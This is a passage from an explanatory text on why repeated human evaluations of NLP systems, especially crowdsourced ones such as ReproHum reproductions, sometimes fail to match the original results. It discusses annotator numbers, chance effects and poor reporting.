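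Repeats with new crowds can also confirm old results. Two repeats of crowdsourced evaluations were reported in 2024. In the repeat of Castro Ferreira and colleagues' 2018 ratings, 12 of 15 pairs of systems kept their order, and in the repeat of Shardlow and Nawaz's 2019 rankings, all six pairs did. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum #0744-02*, and a lab in Heidelberg each repeated a crowdsourced comparison of paraphrases by Hosking and Lapata (2021). Both used 120 annotators and found the original ranking. A changed crowd is an even less likely explanation for the differing results in the evaluation of meeting summaries, which the ReproNLP overview does not list as crowdsourced. Its two repeats, reported in the same year, disagreed with each other as much as one of them did with the original.

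Poor reporting can't be the main cause of these failures, because the ReproHum organisers had obtained detailed information from the original researchers, so the labs knew far more than any reader of the papers. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, list poor practice and the chance selection of annotators or texts as possible causes. With four annotators and ten meetings, chance alone could have had a large effect.

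Poor reporting prevents anyone from finding out why a repeated evaluation gives different results. Mahamood (2023), in *Reproduction of Human Evaluations in: "It's not Rocket Science"*, repeated a study in which Mechanical Turk workers judged whether story continuations were plausible. The original paper reported neither the number of workers nor any rule for selecting them. Mahamood recruited 45 for one task and 35 for the other. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.68 to 0.39. The shares of human-written continuations that workers found plausible hardly changed, but one model's share fell from 68% to 48%, a difference of five texts out of 25.

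Mahamood suspected that the repeat used a different type of worker but could not check. The 2025 overview lists 7 and 4 workers for the original tasks, so the repeat also had a much larger and probably more varied group. If the original paper had reported those numbers, he could have recruited groups of the same size and ruled out one explanation.

Researchers could separate the effect of the crowd from that of missing information by repeating their own evaluations a year later, with the same files and instructions. If the results differed, missing information could not be the cause, so the difference would have to come from a changed crowd or from chance. Running two repeats at the same time, with separate groups from the same platform, would show how much results vary by chance.
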